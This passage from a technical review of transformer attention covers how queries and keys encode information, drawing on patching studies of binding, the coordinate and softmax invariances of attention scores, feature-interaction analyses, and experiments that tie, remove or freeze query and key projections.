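The query shift alone multiplied the attention ratio by about 14, and the key shift alone multiplied it by about 8. Applying both left it almost unchanged, as expected when the new query matches the new key at the original position. The answer did not recover quite as fully. It shifted by 1.57, which is well below the shift from either side alone but still about three times the shift from the random direction.

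Shifting only the box keys moved attention a good deal but hardly changed the answer. The causal mask may explain this. In *Box S contains the sock*, the letter S comes before *sock*, so the value at S can't contain the object, and extra attention to S can't directly help the head name the sock.

### Why the other models gave different results

The next table gives the attention shifts in all four models when the box and object keys are shifted together. The last column comes from a short calculation.

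| Model | Query | Keys | Both | Keys minus query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In Gemma 3 12B, the two shifts canceled when applied together, but each alone changed the attention ratio by only about a third. In the Llama models, the query shift did almost nothing or moved attention slightly in the wrong direction, and adding it to the key shift left most or all of the key shift's redirection of attention in place. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama models rely more on the key side.

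The missing cancellation is not a second anomaly, because it follows from the weak query shift. Let $D = \mu^K(j) - \mu^K(i)$ be the difference between the two average keys. A query shift $\Delta q$ changes the average gap between their scores in proportion to $\Delta q \cdot D$. Exchanging the keys turns $D$ into $-D$, so the same query shift then has the opposite effect:

$$\Delta R_{\text{both}} \approx \Delta R_{\text{keys}} - \Delta R_{\text{query}}$$

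This is approximate because $\Delta R$ pools several tokens and heads, but it comes within 0.1 of the measured value in every model except Gemma 2 9B. The remaining question is why the query shift had so little effect in the Llama models when the key shift had so much.

The same calculation suggests an answer that involves no selection by the keys. If $\Delta q \cdot D$ is zero, the average difference in score between the two average keys is the same whichever ID the query is for. This would be true of a head that always favored the more recent box, whose attention would move when the keys were exchanged but not when the request changed. Reporting the shifts from ID 0 to ID 1 separately from the reverse shifts would test this, because a fixed preference would give key effects of opposite signs in the two directions.

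**A difference between model families.** Both Llama models show the same pattern, and low accuracy doesn't explain it. Llama 3.2 3B solved only 71% of the examples, but the three shifts on those examples were −0.48, 1.36 and 1.73, almost the same as before. However, two models per family is a small sample, and the query effect differs about tenfold in size between the two Gemma models. Llama models can also carry requests in their queries, as the filter heads in Llama-70B do, so any family difference would have to be specific to this kind of binding.

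**The wrong heads.** Oh and Demberg selected heads in five rounds of path patching, keeping the same number per round for every model, and then removed those that contributed little. The group they shifted was meant to control which position the model reads from. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying this group's attention patterns did not redirect the answer as it did in the other models, so the group probably had a different function there. In Gemma 3 12B, the group contains 29 heads spread from the first layer to the second-to-last, compared with 17 heads in the middle and later layers of Gemma 2 9B. Averaging over all 29 heads could hide an effect present in only a few. The choice of heads is a weaker explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, where copying the attention patterns did redirect the answer.

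Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their directions may underestimate the mechanism if the model doesn't represent binding IDs in a simple linear way. The model could also find the box by its name instead of its order, and averages could miss this. After the swap, the query could contain the letter S, and the keys in the sentence about Box S could contain the same letter. Suppose a head represents S as +1 and R as −1 in both queries and keys. The product is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so the head always finds the right box. But if S comes first in half the prompts and second in the other half, the average query and key for each place are 0, so the estimated shift is also 0.

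The attention-pattern experiment couldn't detect this. Its donor moved Box S from second place to first, so a head that searched for the name S would also have moved its attention to the first place.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, introduced a method that can detect such a signal. They average the products of query and key entries separately for pairs that match on some feature and pairs that don't, and subtract:

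$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

In the example with R and S, this gives 1 − (−1) = 2, although every average query and key is 0. Decomposing $\Delta C$ then gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, along which queries and keys match. In small attention heads trained on a task with known features, swapping two keys' coordinates along these directions moved all the attention from one position to the other.

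Lee and colleagues also report matching query and key directions for binding in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. This is evidence that the model's queries carry binding information, although it doesn't show that the heads in the swap task use it. The method also depends on the experimenter's choice of feature, and it separates features less well when a head has too few dimensions to keep them apart.

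A few further experiments could distinguish the three explanations:

- Replace the queries in the same Llama heads with real queries from a donor, changing the name of the box and its order independently. If this redirects attention where the estimated shift did not, the averages missed the signal.
- If it doesn't, search all the model's heads for a set whose queries redirect the answer. Success with other heads would mean that the original selection was wrong.
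- If no such set exists, but replacing queries and keys together still moves the answer, the model probably does carry out this lookup differently. Repeating the test on several models from each family would then show whether the difference belongs to the family.

### What each method can detect

Experimenters can replace a whole vector without knowing how the model encodes the request, but this also replaces everything else in the vector, such as a location the model has already worked out. Adding a direction tests a particular hypothesis, and the joint test is more demanding because the algebra doesn't force two separately estimated shifts to cancel. However, a direction may be the right one even if adding it has no effect.

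Gandikota and colleagues found an example of this in the list task, where the comma after each letter records the last panel the model answered from. They estimated a direction for each panel and added it to the residual stream at the colon, before the model had written any letters. The model then began its list after the intended panel in at most 2.2% of images. When they also added the average difference between a comma and a colon, it did so in 96.1% to 97.7% of images. The directions were right, but they worked only when the rest of the vector resembled a comma's.

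*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) also shifts binding IDs by a difference of averages, but estimates the shift on half of the words and tests it on the other half. This guards against finding a shift that works only for particular words. But the shift is applied to the residual stream, so the test can't show whether the effect comes from a query.

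Gandikota and colleagues score the model's answer, which is a strict test but depends on everything that happens after the patched heads. They therefore also checked where attention went in 100 heads known to follow the region being described. Their attention moved to the predicted panel in 73.3% of cases after the query patch, 82.3% after the key patch and 93.0% after both, close to the rates for the answers.

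In the box task, the attention and answer results sometimes differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the key shift alone changed the answer margin by 2.92, while both shifts together changed it by only 1.05, about the same as a random direction (1.02). Most of the redirection therefore canceled in the answer, but the shift in attention barely fell. Part of this difference could come from the box tokens, which count toward the attention measure but can't supply the object. Measuring attention to the object tokens alone would test this.

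## Can a key or a query be interpreted without the other?

Oh and Demberg's query shifts could redirect a head only if its keys differed along the direction of the shift. In every attention head, the effect of a query depends on the keys in the same way, and the effect of a key depends on the queries. A researcher can learn what information a key contains by studying the key alone, but how that information affects attention depends on the queries it is compared with. Two algebraic facts explain this dependence and determine which measurements of keys and queries describe the head itself.

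### Two sets of coordinates for one head

Take any invertible matrix $M$ with as many rows and columns as a key has entries. Multiply all of a head's queries by $M$ and all its keys by the inverse transpose, $M^{-\top}$. Every dot product stays the same:

$$(Mq)\cdot(M^{-\top}k) = q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} k = q \cdot k$$

Replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$ builds the change into the weights. The queries and keys change, but the attention weights and output stay the same. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this in a short lemma. Rotary position encoding restricts the choice of $M$, but it still allows doubling a head's queries and halving its keys.

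In two dimensions, suppose that $M$ and its inverse transpose are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Query | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| First key | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Second key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Query · first key | 3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Query · second key | 1 | 1 |

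The head behaves identically in both coordinate systems, so neither description of its keys is more correct. In the original coordinates, the two keys are perpendicular, and a researcher might conclude that the head stores two unrelated properties, one in each entry. In the new coordinates, the angle between the keys is 135 degrees, and both entries of the first key are nonzero.

The size of an entry is no more reliable. If $M$ multiplies the first entry by 10 and the second by 0.1, a query of (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1) and a key of (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 10). The dot product is still 2, but the query now seems mostly about the first property and the key mostly about the second. Principal components, which pick out the directions along which vectors vary most, depend on the coordinates for the same reason.

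*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts $d_k^2$ degrees of freedom in a head's query and key weights that training cannot determine, one for each entry of the matrix $M$. In the smaller model of Vaswani and colleagues, that is 4,096 out of 65,536, or one sixteenth. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) extends the analysis to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share each set of keys. These heads must all use the same $M$, because any change to the shared keys applies to all of them.

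Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, shows that this freedom can distort the choice of which heads to remove from a model. Some researchers make that choice by the size of the gradient with respect to each head's weights. Kim multiplied the query weights in each head by a constant and divided the key weights by the same constant, using different constants for different heads. In one text classifier, the two versions made identical predictions, but their heads ranked differently by gradient size. Four of the 22 heads chosen for removal were different, and accuracy after removal was 50.92% for one version and 94.84% for the other.

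Attribution patching, which also uses gradients, doesn't have this problem. Its estimate multiplies a change in the query by the gradient with respect to the query. Switching to new coordinates multiplies the change by $M$ and the gradient by $M^{-\top}$, so their product stays the same.

Training probably doesn't produce very lopsided coordinates. In the eight public models Kim examined, balancing the sizes of the paired weight matrices required scaling by factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. This may be why methods that rely on a model's own coordinates often give sensible results, but $M$ can change more than overall size.

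### What the softmax ignores

The second piece of algebra concerns the softmax. Adding the same number $c$ to every score of one asking position leaves its attention weights unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{s_{ij}+c}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_{ij}}}{e^c \sum_m e^{s_{im}}} = A_{ij}$$

If every key contains the same component $u$, so that $k_j = u + \delta_j$, then its dot product with a query $q$ is $q \cdot u + q \cdot \delta_j$. The first term is the same at every position, so it cancels in the softmax. In the two-dimensional example, adding (5, 5) to both original keys raises the dot products from 3 and 1 to 23 and 21 but leaves the attention weights at about 0.80 and 0.20.

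Only differences between keys matter, as the difference between two scores makes clear:

$$s_{ij} - s_{im} = \frac{q_i \cdot (k_j - k_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

If all the keys agree along some direction, the query's component in that direction has no effect either.

Probing keys can therefore reveal information that the head can't use. Suppose every key in a prompt records whether the prompt is in English or French. A probe trained on keys from many prompts could recover the language perfectly, but the head couldn't use it to choose between positions, because all the keys in a prompt record the same language.

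Queries and keys differ in how a shared component affects attention. A component shared by all keys cancels in the softmax, but one shared by all queries makes the head favor some positions over others, whatever the query. Many models add a fixed bias vector to their queries and another to their keys. Without rotary encoding, the key bias adds $q_i \cdot b_K$ to every score in row $i$, so deleting it would not change the attention weights. The query bias adds $b_Q \cdot k_j$, which depends on the attended position $j$ and can therefore change where the head attends.

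The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ stays the same under any change of coordinates, because $M$ cancels inside it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), which compares separately trained models, therefore describes each head by this product and the corresponding product for values and outputs. If $a$ is a direction in the residual stream at the asking position and $b$ is one at the attended position, then $a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, b$ measures how much the two together raise or lower the dot product. Because this number doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates either, a matching pair of directions is a feature of the head, although neither direction is one by itself.

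### Why patching still works

This doesn't undermine the patching results, because a patch happens within one model with fixed weights, where the donor's keys and the recipient's queries are in the same coordinates. Rewriting the whole model in new coordinates would multiply the donor's key by $M^{-\top}$ and the recipient's query by $M$, leaving their score unchanged. The experiments in which Cheng and colleagues restored a single key, or Gandikota and colleagues exchanged whole queries, would therefore give the same results in any coordinates. Oh and Demberg's shifts would too, because averages of queries and keys are transformed by the same matrices as the individual vectors.

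A change of coordinates also can't move information from one position to another, so if the key at *Oslo* depends on *Anna*, it does so in any coordinates. It is therefore safe to say that the key contains information about the preceding name, but less safe to say that a particular direction in the key means that name, because the effect of moving along that direction depends on the queries.

Measurements of length need more care, because a vector that is short in one set of coordinates can be long in another. Oh and Demberg compared their shifts with random shifts of the same length, and the edits to DINOv2's queries used the smallest change that would transfer a spatial request. Both experiments still show what happened in the trained model, but the same model rewritten in other coordinates could give a different random control, or a different smallest edit with different side effects.

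### A three-dimensional match in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to interpret queries and keys in a large model. It studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions with options labeled A to D. A few heads at the final token attend to the label of the correct answer and copy its letter into the output. Each label comes before its answer, so the causal mask keeps that answer out of the label's key. Other heads bring information from the text of the correct answer to the final token, where it enters the query.

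To find out what the two sides match on, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries at the final token and keys at the labels from 1,024 prompts. They divided each vector into an average, written here as $\bar q$ or $\bar k$, and a remainder, $\tilde q$ or $\tilde k$. This splits the dot product into four terms:

$$(\bar q + \tilde q) \cdot (\bar k + \tilde k) = \bar q \cdot \bar k + \tilde q \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot \tilde k + \tilde q \cdot \tilde k$$

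The first two terms contain the average key, so they are the same for all four labels and can't affect which one the head chooses. They may still help distinguish labels from other tokens. The third term could favor the correct label if its key contained a mark of correctness, since the average query would then be enough to detect it. But only the fourth term contained much information about which label was correct, so the choice depended on what was specific to each query and each key.

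The researchers then reduced the remainders to three dimensions, which captured roughly 65% to 80% of their variation. Patching in attention computed from these reduced queries and keys worked as well as using the full vectors. The keys formed four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron, one for each letter, and the queries pointed toward the matching clusters, though the queries were less cleanly separated. The finding that differences within each cluster hardly mattered is more informative than the number of dimensions, since four points can differ from their average in at most three dimensions.

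This looked like a code for an item's place in a list, with keys for "first item", "second item" and so on, and a query for the required item. Lieberum and colleagues tested this interpretation by changing the prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | The three dimensions worked about as well as before |
| Random capital letters as labels | They recovered only a third to half of the loss |
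| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The model did poorly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing |

Here "loss" is the error in predicting the correct label, and recovering it means undoing the error that the wrong attention causes. The dimensions seem to encode both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. With random letters, the queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions, but they were closer to their averages, so the match was weaker. The choice of letters shouldn't have mattered if the dimensions had encoded only an item's place.

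Lieberum and colleagues found the three dimensions by pooling the queries and keys and taking the directions of greatest variation. They could have found different dimensions if Chinchilla's queries and keys had been rewritten in a way that left its attention scores unchanged. The patch shows that these dimensions were enough for the standard task, but not that they are the head's natural units.

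### Searching for directions that match

Lee and colleagues' method, contrastive covariances, avoids part of this problem because it starts from products of queries and keys. A change of coordinates turns the contrast $\Delta C$ between matching and non-matching pairs into $M\,\Delta C\,M^{-1}$. This preserves the rank, which is the number of independent pairs of directions, and the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the average dot product for matching pairs minus the average for the others. But the directions that the decomposition returns can change, because it requires the query directions to be perpendicular to one another, and likewise the key directions.

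Lee and colleagues tested the method on their small attention heads with known features. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each feature, provided that the features fit into the head together. They then applied it to filter heads in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of five categories, such as fruits, animals and vehicles, $\Delta C$ had a rank of one, so a single direction in the queries matched a single direction in the keys. Next, they took the keys of two items, one in the requested category and one outside it, and swapped the keys' components in the five-dimensional space for all the categories. This moved much more attention to the item outside the category than swapping five random dimensions did. Not all of the attention moved, so these heads also match on something else.

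In prompts that placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them, binding involved at least two matches. The match on order (the third object with the third box) usually took two or three dimensions, and the match on the object's identity usually took nine or ten. Swapping either component between two keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. One key can therefore identify the same item in two ways, and how much each one matters depends on what the query contains.

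The method can also split an individual attention score into parts. Lee and colleagues divided a query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, then took the dot product of each part with every key. For each key, the three results add up to the original score. In their example, identity contributed more to the head's scores than order did, and a visible share of the scores remained unexplained. Any overlap between the order and identity parts counts toward whichever part the researchers remove first, so these shares are not exact properties of the head.

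In the plots of these vectors, the direction of greatest variation in the combined queries and keys separated all the queries from all the keys. To the extent that the keys share a component, it has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to every score for a given query and the softmax cancels it out. The separation therefore may not be strong evidence that queries and keys have different roles.

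### Dividing a score into pairs of features

Researchers can use dictionary learning to look for features without choosing them in advance. It describes each activation as the sum of a few entries from a large learned list. Applying it to queries and keys separately would be wasteful, because much of their variation has no effect on attention. It also wouldn't show which query features interact with which key features.

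Bilinear sparse dictionary learning, a method from 2024, trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors themselves. Different coordinates for the queries and keys can give the same pattern, so training also penalizes dictionaries that move away from the model's own queries and keys. A second stage learns which pairs of features the head needs and removes the rest. In three layers of GPT-2 small, this removed more than 99.9% of the possible combinations of a query feature, a key feature and a head. Most of the features had stopped responding to any input, which inflates that figure. Among the features that still responded, the method removed 80% to 90% of the combinations.

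Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead learn features of the residual stream and use the head's own weights to combine them. If the features $u_f$ are active with strengths $a_f$ at the asking position and $b_f$ at the attended position, then

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g \left(u_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_g\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

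Each term is the contribution of one feature on the query side and one on the key side. The terms use only the product of the query and key weight matrices, so they don't depend on the head's coordinates. They are still limited by the learned features, which leave part of the residual stream unexplained.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the narrator loves visiting *Aunt Mary Sue*. A later sentence stops after *Aunt Mary*, and the model continues it with *Sue*. Two pairs of features help the relevant heads find the first *Sue*. A query feature for *Mary* matches a key feature for "token after *Mary*", as in the standard account of induction heads. A query feature for the names of aunts and uncles also matches a key feature for such names. The cross terms, such as the query feature for *Mary* with the key feature for aunts' and uncles' names,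 were weak. A list of the key's features therefore wouldn't show which query feature each one matches.

They also tested the match on aunts' names in a similar prompt about *Aunt Sally*. They removed the key's feature for the names of aunts and uncles at *Sally*, but only where certain heads compute their attention. The model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted other typical names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suggest this is because later heads otherwise compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

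A question about bananas shows most clearly that a key feature has no fixed effect. The prompt asks for a yes or no answer to whether the color of a banana is yellow, and one version replaces *yellow* with *red*. At the color word, two groups of heads compare the color with the earlier word *banana*:

| Color in the query | Effect of the banana key in "concordance" heads | Effect in "discordance" heads |
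|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| Red | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

The banana features in the key attract attention in half of these cases and repel it in the other half. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side, attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and the model's answer changed from yes to no. The same heads also helped the model check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

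This conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the learned features. The eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ tend to be positive if a head attends where the query and key sides are alike and negative if it attends where they differ. They were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads.

The query's bias can also affect where a head attends. In a multiple-choice question, some of Haiku's heads attend to the text of the correct answer because a "correct answer" feature in the key interacts with both the query's features and its bias. The bias gives these heads some tendency to attend to correct answers whatever the prompt asks. A key bias couldn't do this, because it would add the same amount to all of a query's attention scores, and the softmax would cancel it.

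The method's main limitation is that it explains scores, not attention weights. Suppose one pair of features adds 10 to the score at every position, while another adds 2 at a single position. The first pair would top the list, although it has no effect on where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attends to one position may require looking at why it doesn't attend to the others, and they still do this by hand.

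*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional features that earlier parts of a model write and an attention head then reads. It compares each token with the average of the other tokens, so any term that adds equally to every score cancels.

### Dividing the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose the weights of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, instead of its activations. They express each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. They train the subcomponents so that only a few are needed for any given token and the others can be removed in any combination without much effect on the model's output.

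If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are each written as a sum of subcomponents, every attention score becomes a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. One attention layer had 15 active query and 48 active key subcomponents, which makes 720 possible pairs. Most subcomponents spanned several heads.

The most frequently active query subcomponent was active on nearly every token. A researcher examining it alone would learn only that, because its role depended on the key subcomponent it was paired with. One key subcomponent was also active on nearly every token, and together the two raised the scores of nearby tokens, which produced attention to the recent past. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in several heads, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Another key subcomponent was active mainly on punctuation, line breaks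 and a few common words. Paired with it, the same query subcomponent directed attention to the last boundary in the text, which was often further back.

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the size of a subcomponent's weights in each head as a first sign that it works across several heads, though they call this weak evidence. It is especially weak because multiplying a head's query weights and dividing its key weights by the same factor leaves its attention scores unchanged. This scaling doesn't affect the interaction between a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, because it cancels in their product.

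A second query subcomponent responds strongly to almost all linking verbs, such as *is*, *seems* and *remains*, but removing it usually matters only when the verb follows a word such as *it*, *there* or *here*. In a phrase like *he was excited*, where the query has no matching key, removing it has little effect on the model's output.

The difference arises because this query subcomponent interacts strongly with only two key subcomponents. One responds to *it*, and the other responds mainly to *there* but also to *here* and *it*. If neither is active earlier in the text, the query subcomponent hardly changes the attention pattern. A researcher who looked only at its activity would describe it as a detector of linking verbs, but together with the two key subcomponents it is better described as a detector of phrases such as *it is* and *there seems*.

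The pair also explains some of the head's mistakes. A linking verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence. The match depends only on the verb, the word *it* and the distance between them, and none of these identifies the verb's grammatical subject.

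## Does a transformer need separate query and key projections?

Attention scores depend only on the product of a head's query and key matrices, so a simpler design might need only one of them. Researchers have tried tying the two, using one matrix for both queries and keys, and have also tried removing the query matrix. Both changes save the same number of parameters, but only tying restricts which positions can match.

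### What tying does to the scores

With a single matrix $W$, each position has one vector, $k_i = W x_i$, which serves as both its query and its key. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{k_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = s_{ji}$$

so any two positions give each other the same score. Their attention weights can still differ, because the softmax normalises the scores of each asking position separately.

Tying also favors attention to oneself. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

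$$k_i \cdot k_j \le \|k_i\|\,\|k_j\| \le \max\left(\|k_i\|^2, \|k_j\|^2\right)$$

If queries and keys share a projection, the dot product of position $i$ with itself is $\|k_i\|^2$, so the dot product between two positions can't be larger than both of their dot products with themselves. If all the vectors also have the same length, no position can have a larger dot product with another position than with itself.

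An induction head shows why this matters. In *Anna Oslo Ben Rome Anna*, its query at position 5 contains the current word, Anna, and its key at position 2 contains the previous word, also Anna. At each position, a tied head must put both the current and previous words in one vector, here by adding them. Suppose each word is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to the others.

| Position | Word | Previous word | Dot product with position 5, separate | Dot product with position 5, tied |
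|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Oslo | Anna | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ben | Oslo | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Rome | Ben | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Anna | Rome | 0 | 2 |

The tied head can't distinguish *Oslo*, which follows the first *Anna*, from *Rome*, which precedes the second. Weighting the current and previous words differently doesn't help, because positions 2 and 4 still get equal scores and position 5 still gets a higher one. Tying should do less harm to the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues describe, in which the address and the pointer contain copies of the same reference.

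Other parts of a transformer can ease these limits. A causal mask lets only the later of two positions attend to the earlier one, so the model uses only one of their two equal scores. However, the mask doesn't affect self-scores or the tie between *Oslo* and *Rome*. Forbidding positions to attend to themselves removes the self-scores from the softmax but leaves the other scores symmetric. Position encoding can break the symmetry by adding a term to each score that depends on which position supplies the query. RoPE leaves the scores symmetric because it rotates the single vector that serves as both query and key at each position, but it can make the score between two words depend on their order.

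*Does Self-Attention Need Separate Weights in Transformers?* (2024) proposes a compromise in which queries and keys share a matrix, but each entry of the result is scaled by one factor for queries and another for keys. The scores are still symmetric, because an entry's two factors are multiplied together whichever position supplies the query. But if the factors have opposite signs, that entry lowers a position's score for itself, so the limit set by the self-scores no longer applies.

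### Tests of tied projections

Reformer, a memory-saving transformer from 2020, already used shared queries and keys. It sorts them into buckets to avoid comparing every pair, and Weights & Biases' *Reformer Reproducibility Report* explains that sharing gives each bucket equal numbers of queries and keys. Weights & Biases' *Experiments* reports the claim that sharing does not make performance worse.

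*Key-Value Transformer* (Borji, 2023) compared tied and standard attention on 13 small tasks. Average accuracy was almost the same on list-manipulation tasks (0.854 tied, 0.851 standard) and on image tasks (0.766 tied, 0.767 standard). The tied model was clearly worse at continuing a sequence of written numbers, and Borji drew no firm conclusion.

The same researcher, now publishing as Ali Kayyam, led a larger test. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2026) trained language models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The standard model had 16 heads per layer. The last column below follows from the matrix sizes.

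| Design | Perplexity | Increase | Attention parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queries, keys and values | 5.11 | – | – |
| Keys tied to values | 5.27 | 3.1% | 25% |
| Queries tied to keys | 5.36 | 4.9% | 25% |
| All three tied | 6.41 | 25.4% | 50% |
| 16 query heads sharing 4 sets of keys and values | 5.15 | 0.7% | 37.5% |
| 16 query heads sharing 1 set of keys and values | 5.19 | 1.5% | 47% |

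Tying queries to keys modestly reduces performance. The loss of parameters is unlikely to explain the drop, because the two designs in the last rows remove more parameters but lose less performance. Kayyam and colleagues also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, but none with tied queries and keys, so it is unclear whether the drop shrinks in larger models.

They attribute the drop in performance to symmetric attention, which they say breaks the directionality that language modeling needs. But the causal mask already makes attention one-way, as they acknowledge when explaining why they didn't add their position term to the language models. A likelier cause is that a tied head can't use one kind of information in its queries and another in its keys.

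Results on small tasks suggest that self-scores matter too. Tied models scored 0.475 at reversing a list of digits and 0.471 at swapping its two halves, compared with 0.529 and 0.524 for standard models. Both tasks are symmetric, although Kayyam and colleagues again attribute the gap to the lack of direction. To reverse five digits, position 1 needs the digit at position 5, and position 5 needs the digit at position 1. The tied models' attention maps for reversal formed an X, as the limit on self-scores predicts, with one diagonal for the required positions and another for each position attending to itself.

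When each score included a learned term that depended only on the two positions, the tied model's average over five such tasks rose from 0.724 to 0.761, slightly above the standard model's 0.758. But reducing the self-scores directly did not consistently improve results, so self-scores may not be the whole explanation.

Tying the projections did not hurt image classification. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of labeled images, small models with tied projections scored 0.715 and 0.447, compared with 0.700 and 0.430 for separate projections.

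### One set of keys for several queries

The designs in the last two rows of the table share keys and values between heads but give each head its own query matrix. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen3-VL-8B use, has several shared sets of keys and values, while multi-query attention has only one.

The main reason to share keys and values among heads is to save memory. A model that is generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, but not their queries. Sharing four sets among 16 heads therefore reduces this storage by 75%, whereas tying queries to keys doesn't reduce it. Sharing also worsened performance only slightly in the larger models that Kayyam and colleagues trained, which had 32 query heads per layer. Perplexity was 5.004 when each head had its own keys and values, 5.030 with eight shared sets and 5.057 with one.

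One set of addresses can therefore serve several requests. Suppose that the first two entries of a key record shape and the last two record color:

| Panel | Shared key | Dot product with a "star" query, (2,0,0,0) | Dot product with a "red" query, (0,0,2,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red star | (2,0,2,0) | 4 | 4 |
| Blue star | (2,0,0,2) | 4 | 0 |
| Red heart | (0,2,2,0) | 0 | 4 |

The two heads use the same keys, but one attends to the stars and the other to the red shapes. The red star's key matches the first head's query on shape and the second head's query on color, so the key has no single meaning.

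### Removing or freezing the matrices

Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, removed the query matrix instead of tying it to the key matrix. Each head's query is then a fixed slice of the residual stream, 64 of its 768 entries in their models, while a learned matrix still produces the key. The attention scores don't have to be symmetric, because queries and keys are still different vectors.

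They argue that a model could rewrite its residual stream in coordinates that make the query matrix unnecessary, then adjust its other weights to match. In a standard transformer, each layer may need different coordinates, but the residual stream keeps the same coordinates from layer to layer. The proof that every layer's query matrix can be removed therefore covers only simplified transformers. These have no normalisation and either share weights between layers or have no direct path around the feed-forward layers.

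In practice, removing the query matrices worked in ordinary small language models with normalisation and all the usual paths. After training on about 29.5 billion tokens, a model with 117 million parameters and no query matrices had a validation loss of 2.944, the same as a standard model with 124 million. Standard models reduced to about 117 million parameters in other ways had losses of 2.955 and 2.956. However, the model without query matrices used halved attention scores and a peak learning rate 2.7 times as high, while the standard models kept their usual settings. Some of its success may come from this tuning, and Karbevski and Mijoski leave repeated runs and larger models to future work.

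*Beyond Linearity in Attention Projections* (2026) points out that the query matrix is the natural one to remove in grouped-query attention, because several heads share the same keys and values. It proposes replacing that matrix with a nonlinear function, which the surrounding weights could not absorb.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, kept the query and key matrices but froze them at their random starting values. Queries and keys could still depend on the text, because training shaped the residual stream they were computed from. Another model had random attention weights that were the same for every text. The retrieval task was to return the value paired with a given key, from up to 30 pairs.

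| Measure | Standard | Frozen query and key matrices | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity, Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 97% | 11% |

The frozen model formed induction heads and did most of the retrieval task, though its accuracy fell sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grew. Content-based lookup therefore doesn't require trained query and key matrices, although it still requires attention that responds to the content. The rest of the network can learn to produce vectors that match under random matrices.

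Some tasks don't need such a lookup. Rende and Viteritti (2024), in *Are queries and keys always relevant?*, trained transformers to approximate the lowest-energy state of a grid of interacting quantum spins. One version had queries, keys and a term for relative position, while another used learned attention weights that depended only on relative position. On a 10 by 10 grid, the version with queries and keys reached an energy of −0.497025 and the version without them reached −0.497184, where lower is better. Training took 28 hours with queries and keys and 12.5 hours without.

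Rende and Viteritti also found that attention in trained single-layer models with queries and keys hardly depended on the input. They attribute this to correlations between spins fading with distance, so that the positions of two patches largely determine how much one matters to the other. They caution that correlations in language can extend over arbitrarily long distances, so language models may still need attention that depends on content.

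### What training does to separate matrices

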